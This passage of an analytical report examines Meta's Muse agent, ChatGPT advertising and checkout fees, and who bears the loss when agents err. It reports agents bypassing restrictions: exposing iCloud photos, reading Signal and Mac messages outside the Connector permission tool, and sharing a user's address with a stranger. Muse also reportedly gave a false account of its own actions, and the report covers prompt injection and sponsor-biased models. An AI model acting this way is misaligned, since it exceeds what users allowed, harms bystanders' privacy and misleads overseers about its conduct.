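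The flaws are also a good test of Anderson's argument that companies take more care when they bear the losses. An escape from a virtual machine could have exposed Meta's own databases, and the company mobilized several teams and took the problem to its chief executive. Some of the other weaknesses, which mainly exposed users' private messages, remained in November.

### What Meta left for later

Separate virtual machines isolate users' agents from each other, but Meta is still technically able to read the data on them, whether or not its staff ever do. In its launch announcement, Meta promised a version called Muse Confidential VM later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". Meta does not appear to have released this version by December 7, when Muse reached the European Union.

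A user-held key may not protect all of a user's data. Muse currently sends some data out of the virtual machine for the language model to process, and encrypting the machine wouldn't by itself protect that data. The key's value will also depend on whether Meta makes this encryption the default or leaves users to find a setting and look after a key themselves.

Meta can also train its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity have similar defaults for individual customers, but conversations with Muse may include details from a person's email, calendar, shopping and health apps. Meta already lets people turn training off, so no technical obstacle prevented it from making that the default.

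Employees were still finding faults in the week of the release. According to internal posts that Paul saw, one agent was asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, and it got around its restrictions and exposed someone's iCloud photos. An employee who asked Muse to watch for tickets found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, complained that he had to log in again several times within a few minutes. Another employee was delighted, and said Muse had been so useful on a three-week honeymoon that it became "the third participant".

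The ticket and login problems were ordinary bugs that mostly wasted people's time. The iCloud report is more worrying, because the agent reached private data despite restrictions meant to stop it. Meta did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on these incidents.

### How Meta hopes to earn money

Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that most people should be able to do what they need on the free version, and that subscriptions from heavy users help cover computing costs.

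Even if all 10 million downloads had led to a $20 monthly subscription, Meta would earn $2.4 billion a year from them, less than 2% of the more than $130 billion it expected to invest in AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026. The comparison is a bit unfair because that infrastructure also supports other products, but it helps explain why Meta wants Muse to reach billions of people and why it may later want other income from them.

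Muse has no advertising, and Meta promises not to share people's conversations or the data in their virtual machines with its ad systems. That is a stronger promise than Perplexity made before releasing Comet. It also costs Meta potential ad revenue, which is how the company makes most of its money.

The promise as worded covers data that Meta takes from Muse, but it doesn't clearly cover data that reaches Meta from elsewhere as a result of what Muse did. For example, Muse can act on Instagram and Facebook, which collect data of their own. Many shops also report sales to Meta to measure their ads, and those reports might include purchases made by Muse.

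Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. On September 22, Meta added PayPal to Muse, letting people buy from PayPal merchants worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026). The partnership isn't evidence that Meta takes a commission, because more ways to pay are also convenient for users. If Meta starts charging one, it will have a reason to reduce confirmation prompts.

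### An unexpected buyer

Matt Robb, an early user, asked Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), Muse negotiated a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb didn't realize anyone was coming. The account is based on screenshots he posted.

Meta said it was investigating. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or relied on an approval that Robb had already given. If he had chosen a standing permission such as "always allow", Muse may have worked as Meta intended. Meta's executives told Axios that they let previously authorized, lower-risk tasks proceed to limit approval fatigue.

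That is a sound reason to reduce prompts, but giving a stranger someone's home address is not a low-risk task. Meta requires approval for emails and purchases, and could require it for sharing an address too. The prompt would appear only once per sale, before the agent sent the address. Nobody had attacked the agent, so the cause looks more like poor judgment about which actions are sensitive, or an overly broad permission, than a hard technical problem.

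### Private messages on Macs and Android phones

A columnist for Inc. Magazine accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, apparently about the same case, adds that Muse gave a false account of what it was doing. An agent's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence either way, because language models often make up explanations. A log of the files and screens Muse opened would be much stronger evidence.

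The dispute is partly about what counts as permission. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Paul that Muse needs to see and interact with users' computers to work for them, and can access other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. But someone who lets an agent control their Mac for a particular task, such as organizing files, may not expect the same permission to expose their messages.

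Reuters found a similar problem involving Signal, an app that encrypts messages so only the sender and recipient can read them. A Meta employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister, although she didn't remember giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse's default setup on Android included permission to read notifications, which often show the text of new messages.

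Paul tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. On Android, it got the text from notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that help disabled people operate their computers. In both cases it bypassed the Connector tool, where Meta lets people choose which apps Muse can use. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

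Muse read Signal messages that the phone or computer had already decrypted for its owner. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that Muse didn't break Signal's encryption. The tests confirm that Muse had access to the messages, but they don't show how often it reads them without being asked, because the testers asked it to. The employee's report suggests that Muse sometimes did so unprompted.

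Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Meta tests extensively and keeps improving its protections. His point about explicit permission may be compatible with the employees' findings if people approved notification access during setup without realizing what it covered. The Android studies from a decade earlier suggest that many people would do that.

Notification access makes Muse more helpful. For example, Muse can see a message from a user's sister and remind the user to answer. But Meta could have left this access off by default and asked people to turn it on when they wanted reminders. It could also have excluded apps that users hadn't connected. Either change would have been much easier than building Sentinel, so the default is better evidence than a successful prompt injection would be that Meta favored convenience and frequent use.

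### Possible leaks and possible inventions

Other employees received messages that seemed meant for someone else. Paul saw posts about a childcare request that the recipient hadn't made, unwanted career advice, and product orders that nobody had placed. One employee who used Muse for fishing forecasts got an extra line with balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He said he had never discussed banking with Muse or connected a bank account, and feared he was seeing another person's data.

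If so, Muse's most important protection had failed, because one user's agent should have no way to get another user's bank balance. Or the model may have made up the numbers. Roberts said many of the messages that employees had reported as possible mix-ups were hallucinations, false information invented by the model, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right.

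The precise figures are weak evidence, since a language model can invent a believable balance down to the cent. Meta could probably check whether any user's agent had retrieved those two balances, but outsiders can't. Roberts' answer also covers only "many" of the messages, so it doesn't explain the rest. A third possible explanation for some surprising messages is that Muse had read the user's own notifications, as it did with Signal.

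Inventing a balance is a much smaller privacy problem than revealing a real one, but it could still harm someone who relied on the false figure to pay a bill. Muse also gave people false information about purchases, a serious fault in an agent that shops for them.

Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts, many from a group that Meta had set up for reporting problems. The posts show that these incidents happened, or at least that employees believed they had, but give little indication of how often. Meta's employees may also be quicker than most people to notice and report a fault.

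### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg has cited Muse's protections in rejecting calls for industry-wide AI safety standards. He argues that wanting to earn people's trust and avoid legal trouble already gives companies reason to make their products safe.

Muse offers some evidence that commercial incentives can encourage companies to invest in security. No regulator is known to have made Meta delay the release, build Sentinel or offer a $130,000 bounty for a prompt injection. Meta had a poor reputation for privacy, and few people would connect their email to an agent they expected to be careless. Meta's size also made it an obvious target for lawsuits.

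But trust affects a company's earnings only if people notice failures and respond to them. Muse was still regularly at the top of the app charts in mid-November, weeks after the reports about Robb's address and the Mac messages. Meta also limits legal pressure through terms of service that hold users responsible for the agent's actions. Its incentives seem to have worked better against large, visible disasters than against a permission that few people would discover.

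### Apple's new controls

On October 2, 2026, Apple said it would add controls to a Mac setting called Full Disk Access because of the risks AI agents pose, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents* (2026). The setting lets an app read most of the files on a Mac, including data from Mail and Messages. Backup and antivirus programs have good reasons to request it, but an agent with the same access can also send what it reads to a server. Apple promised clearer warnings when agents ask for broad access to files. The change followed complaints about Muse, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple to tighten Mac prompts when AI agents seek full-disk access* (2026).

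Reuters later tested a route other than Full Disk Access, combining screenshots with accessibility tools. Bot Mutiny reports that Apple restricted this route with a system update in mid-November and introduced permissions specifically for agents. Separate permissions make sense because people with disabilities depend on software that uses the accessibility tools, and a general ban would have hurt them.

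As with App Tracking Transparency, Apple could do this without Meta's agreement, and its motives may again be mixed. A fair test of those motives will be whether Apple's own AI features have to show the same warnings when they read the same data.

Users may click through Apple's new warnings as they did with Android's, and the people who wrote the messages stored on a user's Mac won't see a warning.

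### People who never installed Muse

The sister who messaged Meta's employee on Signal had presumably chosen, or at least accepted, an app that keeps messages private. She had no say in whether Muse read her messages. Signal can hide message text in notifications, but only the recipient controls that setting. A sender can make messages disappear after a set time, though this wouldn't necessarily remove what an agent had already read and stored.

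Some of Muse's advertised features depend on information about other people. Meta says Muse can remember the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends dinner invitations. This is useful to a host, but a dietary restriction can reveal someone's religion or illness, and the friend may never learn that Muse has stored it on Meta's servers.

The user can disconnect an app, opt out of training or tell Muse to forget something. Friends, relatives and people in photographs can't change these settings. If the user leaves training on, Meta may train its models on a conversation about a friend's illness, even if the friend has refused such use in all their own accounts. Path created the same externality when it copied its users' address books, but Muse can obtain the contents of people's messages as well as their phone numbers.

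Businesses can defend themselves against agents a little better than a user's friends can. Some banks and retailers block agents, and the restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them. Friends could refuse to write to anyone who uses Muse, but they would first have to know who does, and few would want to give up a friendship over it.

### The release in Europe

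Meta released Muse in the European Union on December 7, 2026, two weeks after its release in Britain and three months after its release in the United States. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) promotes it for tasks such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that adults can use it on iPhones, Android phones and the web, and that most tasks are free, with subscriptions for heavier use. Meta plans to add Muse to its AI glasses in the EU in the coming months.

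GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reports that European users choose separately what Muse can read, whether Meta can use their conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase. Separating these choices is sensible because a person may want help with email without contributing to training. However, the American version offers similar choices, and the effect of the European controls will depend largely on whether the training setting is on by default in Europe too.

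The three-month gap may reflect stricter European privacy law, or just the time Meta needed to add local shops and travel services. It doesn't mean that regulators had cleared the product. According to *Meta Muse* (Schock, 2026), the European Commission confirmed in late November that Meta had announced the launch, but the Commission did not approve it.

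## Advertising and purchase fees in ChatGPT

Meta has kept advertising out of Muse and is still exploring ways to earn money from what people buy through it. OpenAI introduced a purchase fee in ChatGPT in September 2025, scaled it back six months later, and built an advertising business instead.

*ChatGPT Shows Ads* helps explain why OpenAI wanted revenue from advertising and purchase fees. In October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and a reported 35 million of them, or about 4%, subscribed to Plus or Pro. Most of the rest paid nothing for the computing power they used.

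### From a small test to 89 countries

In December 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and paused work on ads, according to PPC Land. The company announced ads six weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI expected them to bring in "low billions" of dollars that year.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month. Advertisers initially had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand views. In May, OpenAI introduced a self-service tool and let advertisers pay per click, which brought in smaller businesses (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By June, the price per thousand views had dropped to $25, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*.

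By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT's ad system, which covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ads still appear only on the free and Go plans, though American advertisers can also reach people who aren't logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. Kitson's (2026) *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* describes a test of 50,000 prompts in which the marketing firm SE Ranking found ads on about a quarter of the commercial ones.

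Annualized ad revenue was $100 million in March, $1 billion at the end of August and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday. The last figure is only about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, while a Go subscriber pays $96. The average is somewhat higher for people who see ads, but OpenAI still has room to earn more from each of them. In November, it also signed deals with two advertising technology firms to fill unused ad slots, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

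Advertising has so far had little direct influence on OpenAI's agents, because the company sells agents mainly to subscribers whose plans have no ads. That could change if it offers agents on the free plan.

### Which chats can influence an ad

When a free user asks ChatGPT for a potluck recipe, one system writes the answer. A separate one turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations of its meaning, and uses them to look for matching ads. A language model trained for this task then interprets the chat and picks candidate ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). OpenAI ranks the candidates by relevance and advertisers' bids combined. The top-ranked ad appears below the answer with a label.

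The current chat can always influence which ads ChatGPT shows. With personalization on, the system can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memories and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Personalization appears to be opt-out. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the main help page on the subject, doesn't state the default, but its screenshot shows both personalization switches on, and the text explains how to turn them off. OpenAI launched ads without personalization in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so it can evidently run its ad business without using past chats.

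A question someone asked about debt last spring could therefore help select an ad they see today. A web page they once attached to a chat could do the same if ChatGPT saved something from it. OpenAI says it doesn't show ads near sensitive topics such as personal health or politics, in temporary chats, or to accounts it believes belong to minors. Users can delete their ad data, which OpenAI then removes within 30 days.

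A free user can turn off personalization without penalty, but one who turns off ads gets fewer messages and may lose image generation and deep research.

### What advertisers receive, and what they supply

Advertisers get totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an ad. OpenAI says they never receive chats, memories, names or email addresses, and that it never sells users' data to them.

A click on an ad can suggest to the advertiser what a user was discussing, even if OpenAI doesn't disclose the chat. For example, a law firm that advertises only in conversations about divorce can guess that a visitor from that ad was discussing divorce, and it learns the visitor's name if they fill in a contact form.

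Advertisers can also upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI checks against its accounts. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) recounts how 404 Media discovered this by buying ads. An advertiser can target the people on its list only if at least 25,000 users match, and it can't see which ones did. OpenAI says it usually deletes the files within 24 hours. The minimum makes it hard to single out one person, but using advertisers' lists is in tension with the help page's statement that ads use "information that stays within ChatGPT".

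Shops can also report purchases to OpenAI through the OpenAI Pixel, a piece of code on their websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) lists the Pixel among its tools for measuring whether ads work. These reports give OpenAI a record of what people bought, in addition to what they asked ChatGPT about. Shops' reports to Meta might similarly reveal purchases made by Muse.

OpenAI also advertises itself, and to do so it shares identifiers and some browsing information with marketing partners unless the user opts out. It acknowledges that some US state laws class this as targeted advertising. The opt-out is under "Marketing Privacy", separate from the ad controls, so someone who turned off personalized ads in ChatGPT could easily miss it.

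### How Instant Checkout worked

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the United States on September 29, 2025, beginning with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. It let people buy a product without leaving the chat, in roughly these steps:

1. The user asked for, say, a ceramic mug under $40, and ChatGPT showed some products. Those that supported the feature had a "Buy" button.
2. The user pressed it and confirmed the order, address and payment method.
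3. ChatGPT sent the order to the shop, which calculated tax and shipping and accepted or declined it.
4. Stripe, which handled the payment, issued a token that worked only for that shop and up to a set amount. The shop charged the token, so it never needed the card number from ChatGPT.
5. The shop sent the mug and remained responsible for returns. It paid OpenAI a fee on the completed purchase, and the buyer paid nothing extra.

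OpenAI called the fee small, and it was reportedly 4% for shops on Shopify. The company said it did not favor Instant Checkout items in its product results. When several shops sold the same product, however, it ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this was meant to improve the user's experience, but it also favored shops that paid the fee.

In March 2026, OpenAI scaled the feature back. It said the first version had not been flexible enough, and that it would let shops use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. Walmart's explanation was that people who could buy inside ChatGPT completed purchases at about a third of the rate of those who clicked through to its website. The same month, OpenAI announced that ads would expand beyond the United States.

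### What a confirmation prompt costs

When advertisers pay per view, OpenAI earns money as soon as an ad appears. It earns a purchase fee only if the user completes the purchase, so it loses income whenever a buyer backs out at a confirmation prompt.

Take an invented case in which 100,000 people see a $100 product in ChatGPT. With one confirmation prompt, 1,800 of them buy it. Each further prompt makes 10% of the remaining buyers give up. OpenAI's fee is 4%, or $4 a sale, so with *n* extra prompts it earns

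$4 × 1,800 × 0.9ⁿ.

The last column shows what it would earn from an ad at June's price of $25 per thousand views.

| Extra prompts | Purchases | Fee income | Ad income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | $7,200 | $2,500 |
| 1 | 1,620 | $6,480 | $2,500 |
| 2 | 1,458 | $5,832 | $2,500 |

The first extra prompt costs OpenAI $720 in purchase fees and leaves its ad income unchanged. If the seller makes $30 on each product before the $4 fee, it keeps $26, so 180 lost sales cost it $4,680. Sellers would therefore have a stronger reason than OpenAI to want the prompt removed.

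However, some of those 180 people would have bought the wrong thing. If half of the 180 would have returned the product, and OpenAI refunds its fee on returns, the prompt loses OpenAI only $360 in fees and saves the seller from handling 90 returns. A prompt that stops only mistakes could even make money for both companies, but one that appears so often that nobody reads it loses sales and prevents few mistakes.

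Walmart's experience is also a reason to doubt the 10%. Instant Checkout removed steps, and people bought less. Perhaps they wanted to see a familiar basket or combine several items in one delivery. One retailer's result isn't enough to establish how people respond to confirmation prompts, but companies may be wrong to assume that every extra step loses them money.

Advertising has also moved closer to the fee model. By August, OpenAI said that most campaigns paid per click or used bidding that aimed for outcomes such as sales. An advertiser whose clicks don't lead to purchases will eventually bid less. Rijo (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that a click from ChatGPT would have to cost about 26 cents to match Google's rate of return. One known advertiser paid $1.72 per click. A single account is weak evidence of the typical price,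 but if others pay similar prices, OpenAI will have to lower them or get more users to buy from its advertisers.

### Experiments with sponsored products

Language models will generally favor a sponsor if the company running them tells them to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu et al., 2026) tested 23 models with instructions that mildly favored certain airlines. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time.

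Users can undo this, at least in the laboratory. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment with twelve models and found that asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens (a couple of dozen words), defeated the sponsored recommendations. The request takes little effort, but a user who trusts the first answer has no reason to make it.

A product's position can affect whether an AI agent buys it, even when the agent has no instruction to favor it. Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had models from several companies shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices and labels. All the models favored the top row, but the column they favored varied by model. They were less likely to choose a product marked "sponsored" and more likely to choose one the shop endorsed. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated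 market from Microsoft, agents tended to take the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

A company could influence an agent's purchases without showing the user any ads, just by changing the order in which products reach the model. A promise to keep ads separate from answers doesn't mean much unless it covers that order too.

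People are not especially good at noticing paid influence either. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects people's judgments of ads in chatbot answers, cites an experiment in which 179 participants often missed ads that researchers had worked into the text. OpenAI labels its ads and puts them outside the answer, so the result shows a risk of a format OpenAI says it won't use.

None of these experiments tested ChatGPT with its live advertising, so their results may not apply to it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared 1,536 answers from chatbots and from the versions that software developers use. For the same question, ChatGPT's two versions shared an average of only 12% of their source websites. The ChatGPT chatbot stated a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini. The study did not link those preferences to advertising, but they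 suggest how much influence a paid recommendation could have.

Live ads aimed at agents exist elsewhere. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measured ads that some outside tools include in the results they return to agents. These ads enter the model's input by the same route as prompt injection, and the user may never see them.

### OpenAI's promise and the case against it

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles three weeks before the first ad appeared in ChatGPT. Advertising should support wider access to AI and not affect ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI should keep conversations private from advertisers and give users control over advertising. It should also put users' trust ahead of revenue and not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

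OpenAI has a good commercial reason to keep these promises. Most of its income comes from people and businesses that pay for useful answers, and they might leave if they suspected that an advertiser had influenced one. Perplexity, which had once considered using Comet's data for advertising, gave up on ads for much the same reason. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", though OpenAI didn't publish the metrics.

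Critics think the incentive will gradually weaken OpenAI's promises. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post by dfewer on the website of the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers become a second customer, and "the one with the real money". That isn't yet true of OpenAI, which took in $20 billion in 2025, before it had any ads. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model that a company had trained to earn advertising revenue, and doubts that ChatGPT can reliably recognize sensitive topics. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* expects ads that people can't recognize to replace today's labeled boxes.

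The record since February partly supports them. OpenAI started with one ad box under an answer. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad chat with the business's own agent (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). By August OpenAI was also accepting some health and finance advertisers, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the advertising rules since March.

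All of these still carry labels, and OpenAI hasn't weakened its promise about answers. It has changed only its limits on where ads can appear and who can buy them. A Sponsored Agent tests the boundary between answers and ads, because the user goes from asking ChatGPT for advice to asking a seller's agent in what may feel like the same conversation.

### Testing whether the separation holds

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit published in August 2026 and described in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, is the best outside study of the live ads so far. Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads. They found that the ads were clearly separated from the answers.

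In the audit, accounts representing lower-income neighborhoods were also more likely to get ads. The odds fell by 2% for every $1,000 of additional median income. If that pattern held across a $50,000 difference in median income, the odds would be about 64% lower for accounts representing the richer neighborhood. The audit can't explain the difference, which advertisers' targeting or the accounts' conversations could have caused.

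Visual separation is easy to check, but an advertiser could influence an answer without any visible sign. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) reports that 88% of advertisers weren't cited in the answer beside their ad. This is only weak evidence that ads don't influence answers, because KampaignLab is a marketing site and its figure may combine ChatGPT with Google's AI Mode. The other 12% might have been cited because they were well known.

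A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, and compare how often the company is mentioned with how often similar companies that never advertised are. Public libraries of ads shown in ChatGPT, which *CHO-Bench* (2026) used to study how ads are ranked, could help identify the advertisers. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) has already measured brand mentions in 19,200 answers from three AI search engines, repeating each question ten times, so the method is practical.

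Detecting whether advertising has changed ChatGPT's recommendations would take many answers, because ChatGPT often changes its recommendations when someone repeats a question. If it normally mentions a brand in 20% of relevant answers, researchers would need about 300 answers before the advertising and 300 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise to 22%, they would need about 6,500 each time. A fairly careful audit could therefore miss a small bias that could be worth a lot of money across a billion users.

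Researchers could also compare free accounts with paid ones, which have no ads. But if OpenAI trained one model for everybody and rewarded it for steering conversations toward shopping, both groups would get the same skewed answers and the comparison would show no difference. To rule that out, researchers would need access to OpenAI's records to see whether clicks, sales or ad revenue are ever used to train the model or to rank the products it reads. OpenAI could also make the brand test far more convincing by withholding a random selection of ads and letting outsiders check whether the answers changed.

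## Who pays when an agent errs: contract terms and the law

When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, its maker's contract usually leaves the user with the loss, whether the company earns its money from subscriptions, advertising or fees. Laws on contracts, payments and defective products can shift some of that loss to others, but most of these laws predate software that can make purchases.

### What users agree to

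OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, make the user "responsible for actions" that dots and other agents take and for any transactions they make. The user must also give suitable guidance about purchases, provide "oversight appropriate to the task", and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. These duties fit badly with an always-on product that appeals to users because they don't have to watch it. The section on agents doesn't offer a refund from OpenAI.

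OpenAI's general contract, the *Terms of Use* (2026), limits what OpenAI has to pay if a user wins a claim against it. The other four companies have similar limits in their US terms for individuals.

| Company and version | Who answers for the agent's actions | Warranty | Liability cap | Disputes | Must the user indemnify the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January and November 2026 | User | None: "as is" | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out | Only businesses |
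| Perplexity, undated summary by ConductAtlas | User, for claims arising from their use | None: "as is" | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | Arbitration | Yes |
| Google, general terms of May 2024 and Gemini help page of 2026 | User, including for unexpected purchases | "Reasonable skill and care" | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Courts | Only businesses |
| Anthropic, consumer terms of October 2025 | User, for "all activity under the account" | None: "as is" | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | Courts | Yes |
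| Meta, general terms of January 2025 and Muse terms of 2026 | User | None: "as is" | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | Courts | No |

Some rows are less certain than others. ConductAtlas's summaries are machine-written, and another of its pages lists Perplexity's period as twelve months. Google, Anthropic and Meta may have replaced their general terms since the dates shown. Meta's general terms predate Muse, so terms written for that agent could differ on any of these points.

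Indemnifying a company means covering its losses and legal costs when someone else makes a claim against it. If an agent posted a false accusation about a hotel and the hotel sued the agent's maker, the maker could try to use an indemnity clause to make the user pay. A court might refuse to enforce the clause against an ordinary consumer, but it could still frighten a user into settling.

OpenAI's users agree to arbitration, which replaces a court with a private decision-maker. They also give up the right to join a class action, in which many people sue together. If 10,000 users each had a good claim for $240, OpenAI would owe $2.4 million in total, but hardly any users would hire a lawyer to recover that amount. OpenAI does let people use small claims courts, where they don't need a lawyer.

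Caps like these are much older than AI agents, and companies with very different business models use them, so they are weak evidence that pressure to sell agents made any company less careful with users. OpenAI's new section on dots is better evidence because the company wrote it for this product and could have written it differently.

### A wrong $1,400 ticket

Suppose a user gives an agent a credit card and asks it to book a flight to a wedding on June 12. The agent confuses the dates and buys a non-refundable $1,400 ticket for July 12 without asking for confirmation. The user notices three days later.

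If the user had noticed within a day, the mistake might have cost nothing. A US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines either to let people cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or to hold a fare that long without payment. It applies to direct bookings made at least a week before departure. After three days, the airline will probably keep the money.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, an "electronic agent" is software that acts without a person reviewing each step. It can form a binding contract even if nobody looked at the deal, which makes it hard to argue that no contract exists. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, provided the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. An electronic agent is not an agent in the older legal sense of a person who acts for someone else. A customer could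 sue a human travel agent who ignored clear instructions, but nobody can sue a program, so the user has to seek compensation from its maker.

The state act's rule on mistakes doesn't fit this case well. A person who makes an error while dealing with *another party's* electronic agent can cancel if the system gave them no chance to correct it, they report it promptly and they haven't benefited from the purchase. That would help someone who typed 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website. Here the user's own software made the error, and most airlines show a summary page before taking payment. Ordinary contract law also sometimes releases people from contracts they made by mistake, usually when the other side knew or should have known about the mistake, but an airline has no reason to suspect that a July booking is one.

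#### The card issuer

Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The user gave this agent the card and told it to buy a ticket, so the issuer will say the purchase was authorized and the agent carried it out badly. The user can also dispute a charge for something that didn't arrive as agreed, but the airline is ready to provide the flight it sold.

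Debit cards come under different rules. A payment is unauthorized if someone other than the account holder makes it without *actual* authority, which is a slightly easier test for the user to meet. But payments by a person to whom the account holder gave the card or code generally don't count as unauthorized until the account holder tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It isn't clear how a rule about a "person" applies to software. If the agent is only a tool, the bank could argue that the account holder made the payment.

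A user may have a better chance of a refund if an attacker caused the purchase than if the agent got a date wrong. Suppose text planted on a travel site (a prompt injection) makes the agent buy gift cards and send the codes to a stranger. This looks much more like ordinary card fraud, because the stranger had no authority to use the card and the user got no benefit. A bank might still argue that the user chose to give the card to software with a known weakness, and American courts have had few chances to settle the question.

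#### The agent's maker

The user could sue for breach of contract, but the maker promises very little in most of these contracts. A negligence claim is also difficult, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses that a contract already covers. A claim of deceptive advertising may be stronger. If the maker advertised that its agent always asks before buying, and this one didn't, state consumer law might give the user remedies that the contract can't take away.

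Suppose the user wins, has paid $20 a month for a year, and the cap holds. The most they could recover is:

- $240 from OpenAI or Google, leaving a loss of $1,160
- $120 from Anthropic, leaving $1,280
- $120 from Perplexity, or $240 if its period is twelve months
- $100 from Meta, since Muse has been on sale for only about three months

A free user could recover up to $200 from Google and $100 from the others, so the makers would bear between 7% and 17% of the loss, and only after losing a dispute. In the first section's invented example, a maker had to bear 37.5% of the loss before delaying a release became profitable.

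These caps rise with the subscription price, regardless of how much the mistake costs the user. Someone who had paid OpenAI $200 a month for a year would have a cap of $2,400, which is more than the ticket cost. But OpenAI also excludes "indirect" and "consequential" losses, and it could argue that money paid to an airline falls under this exclusion, so it owes nothing.

#### Purchase protection

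Stripe's Link, which Muse can use to pay, offers some free purchase protection. Its help page lists a £250 limit for free returns, which is only about a quarter of this ticket's price, and the protection may not cover tickets at all.

Where the protection applies, Stripe or an insurer covers the loss, and shops and their customers presumably pay for it through fees. The user gets the money back without proving that anyone was at fault, but the protection gives the agent's maker no reason to reduce errors unless Stripe charges makers more when their agents cause more claims. A virtual card with a spending limit does more to prevent losses. A $500 limit would have stopped the $1,400 purchase, though not a $400 ticket for the wrong day.

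Neither purchase protection nor card law helps with harm that isn't a payment, such as Muse giving a stranger Matt Robb's home address.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals court ruling on consumer agents and anti-hacking law concerned whether Perplexity's Comet could shop on Amazon, not who pays for a bad purchase. As the technical blog Educated Guesswork explains, an agent that shops in a person's account has to act as that person, so the shop has difficulty telling them apart. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to have the agent identify itself with a label that would have let Amazon block it.

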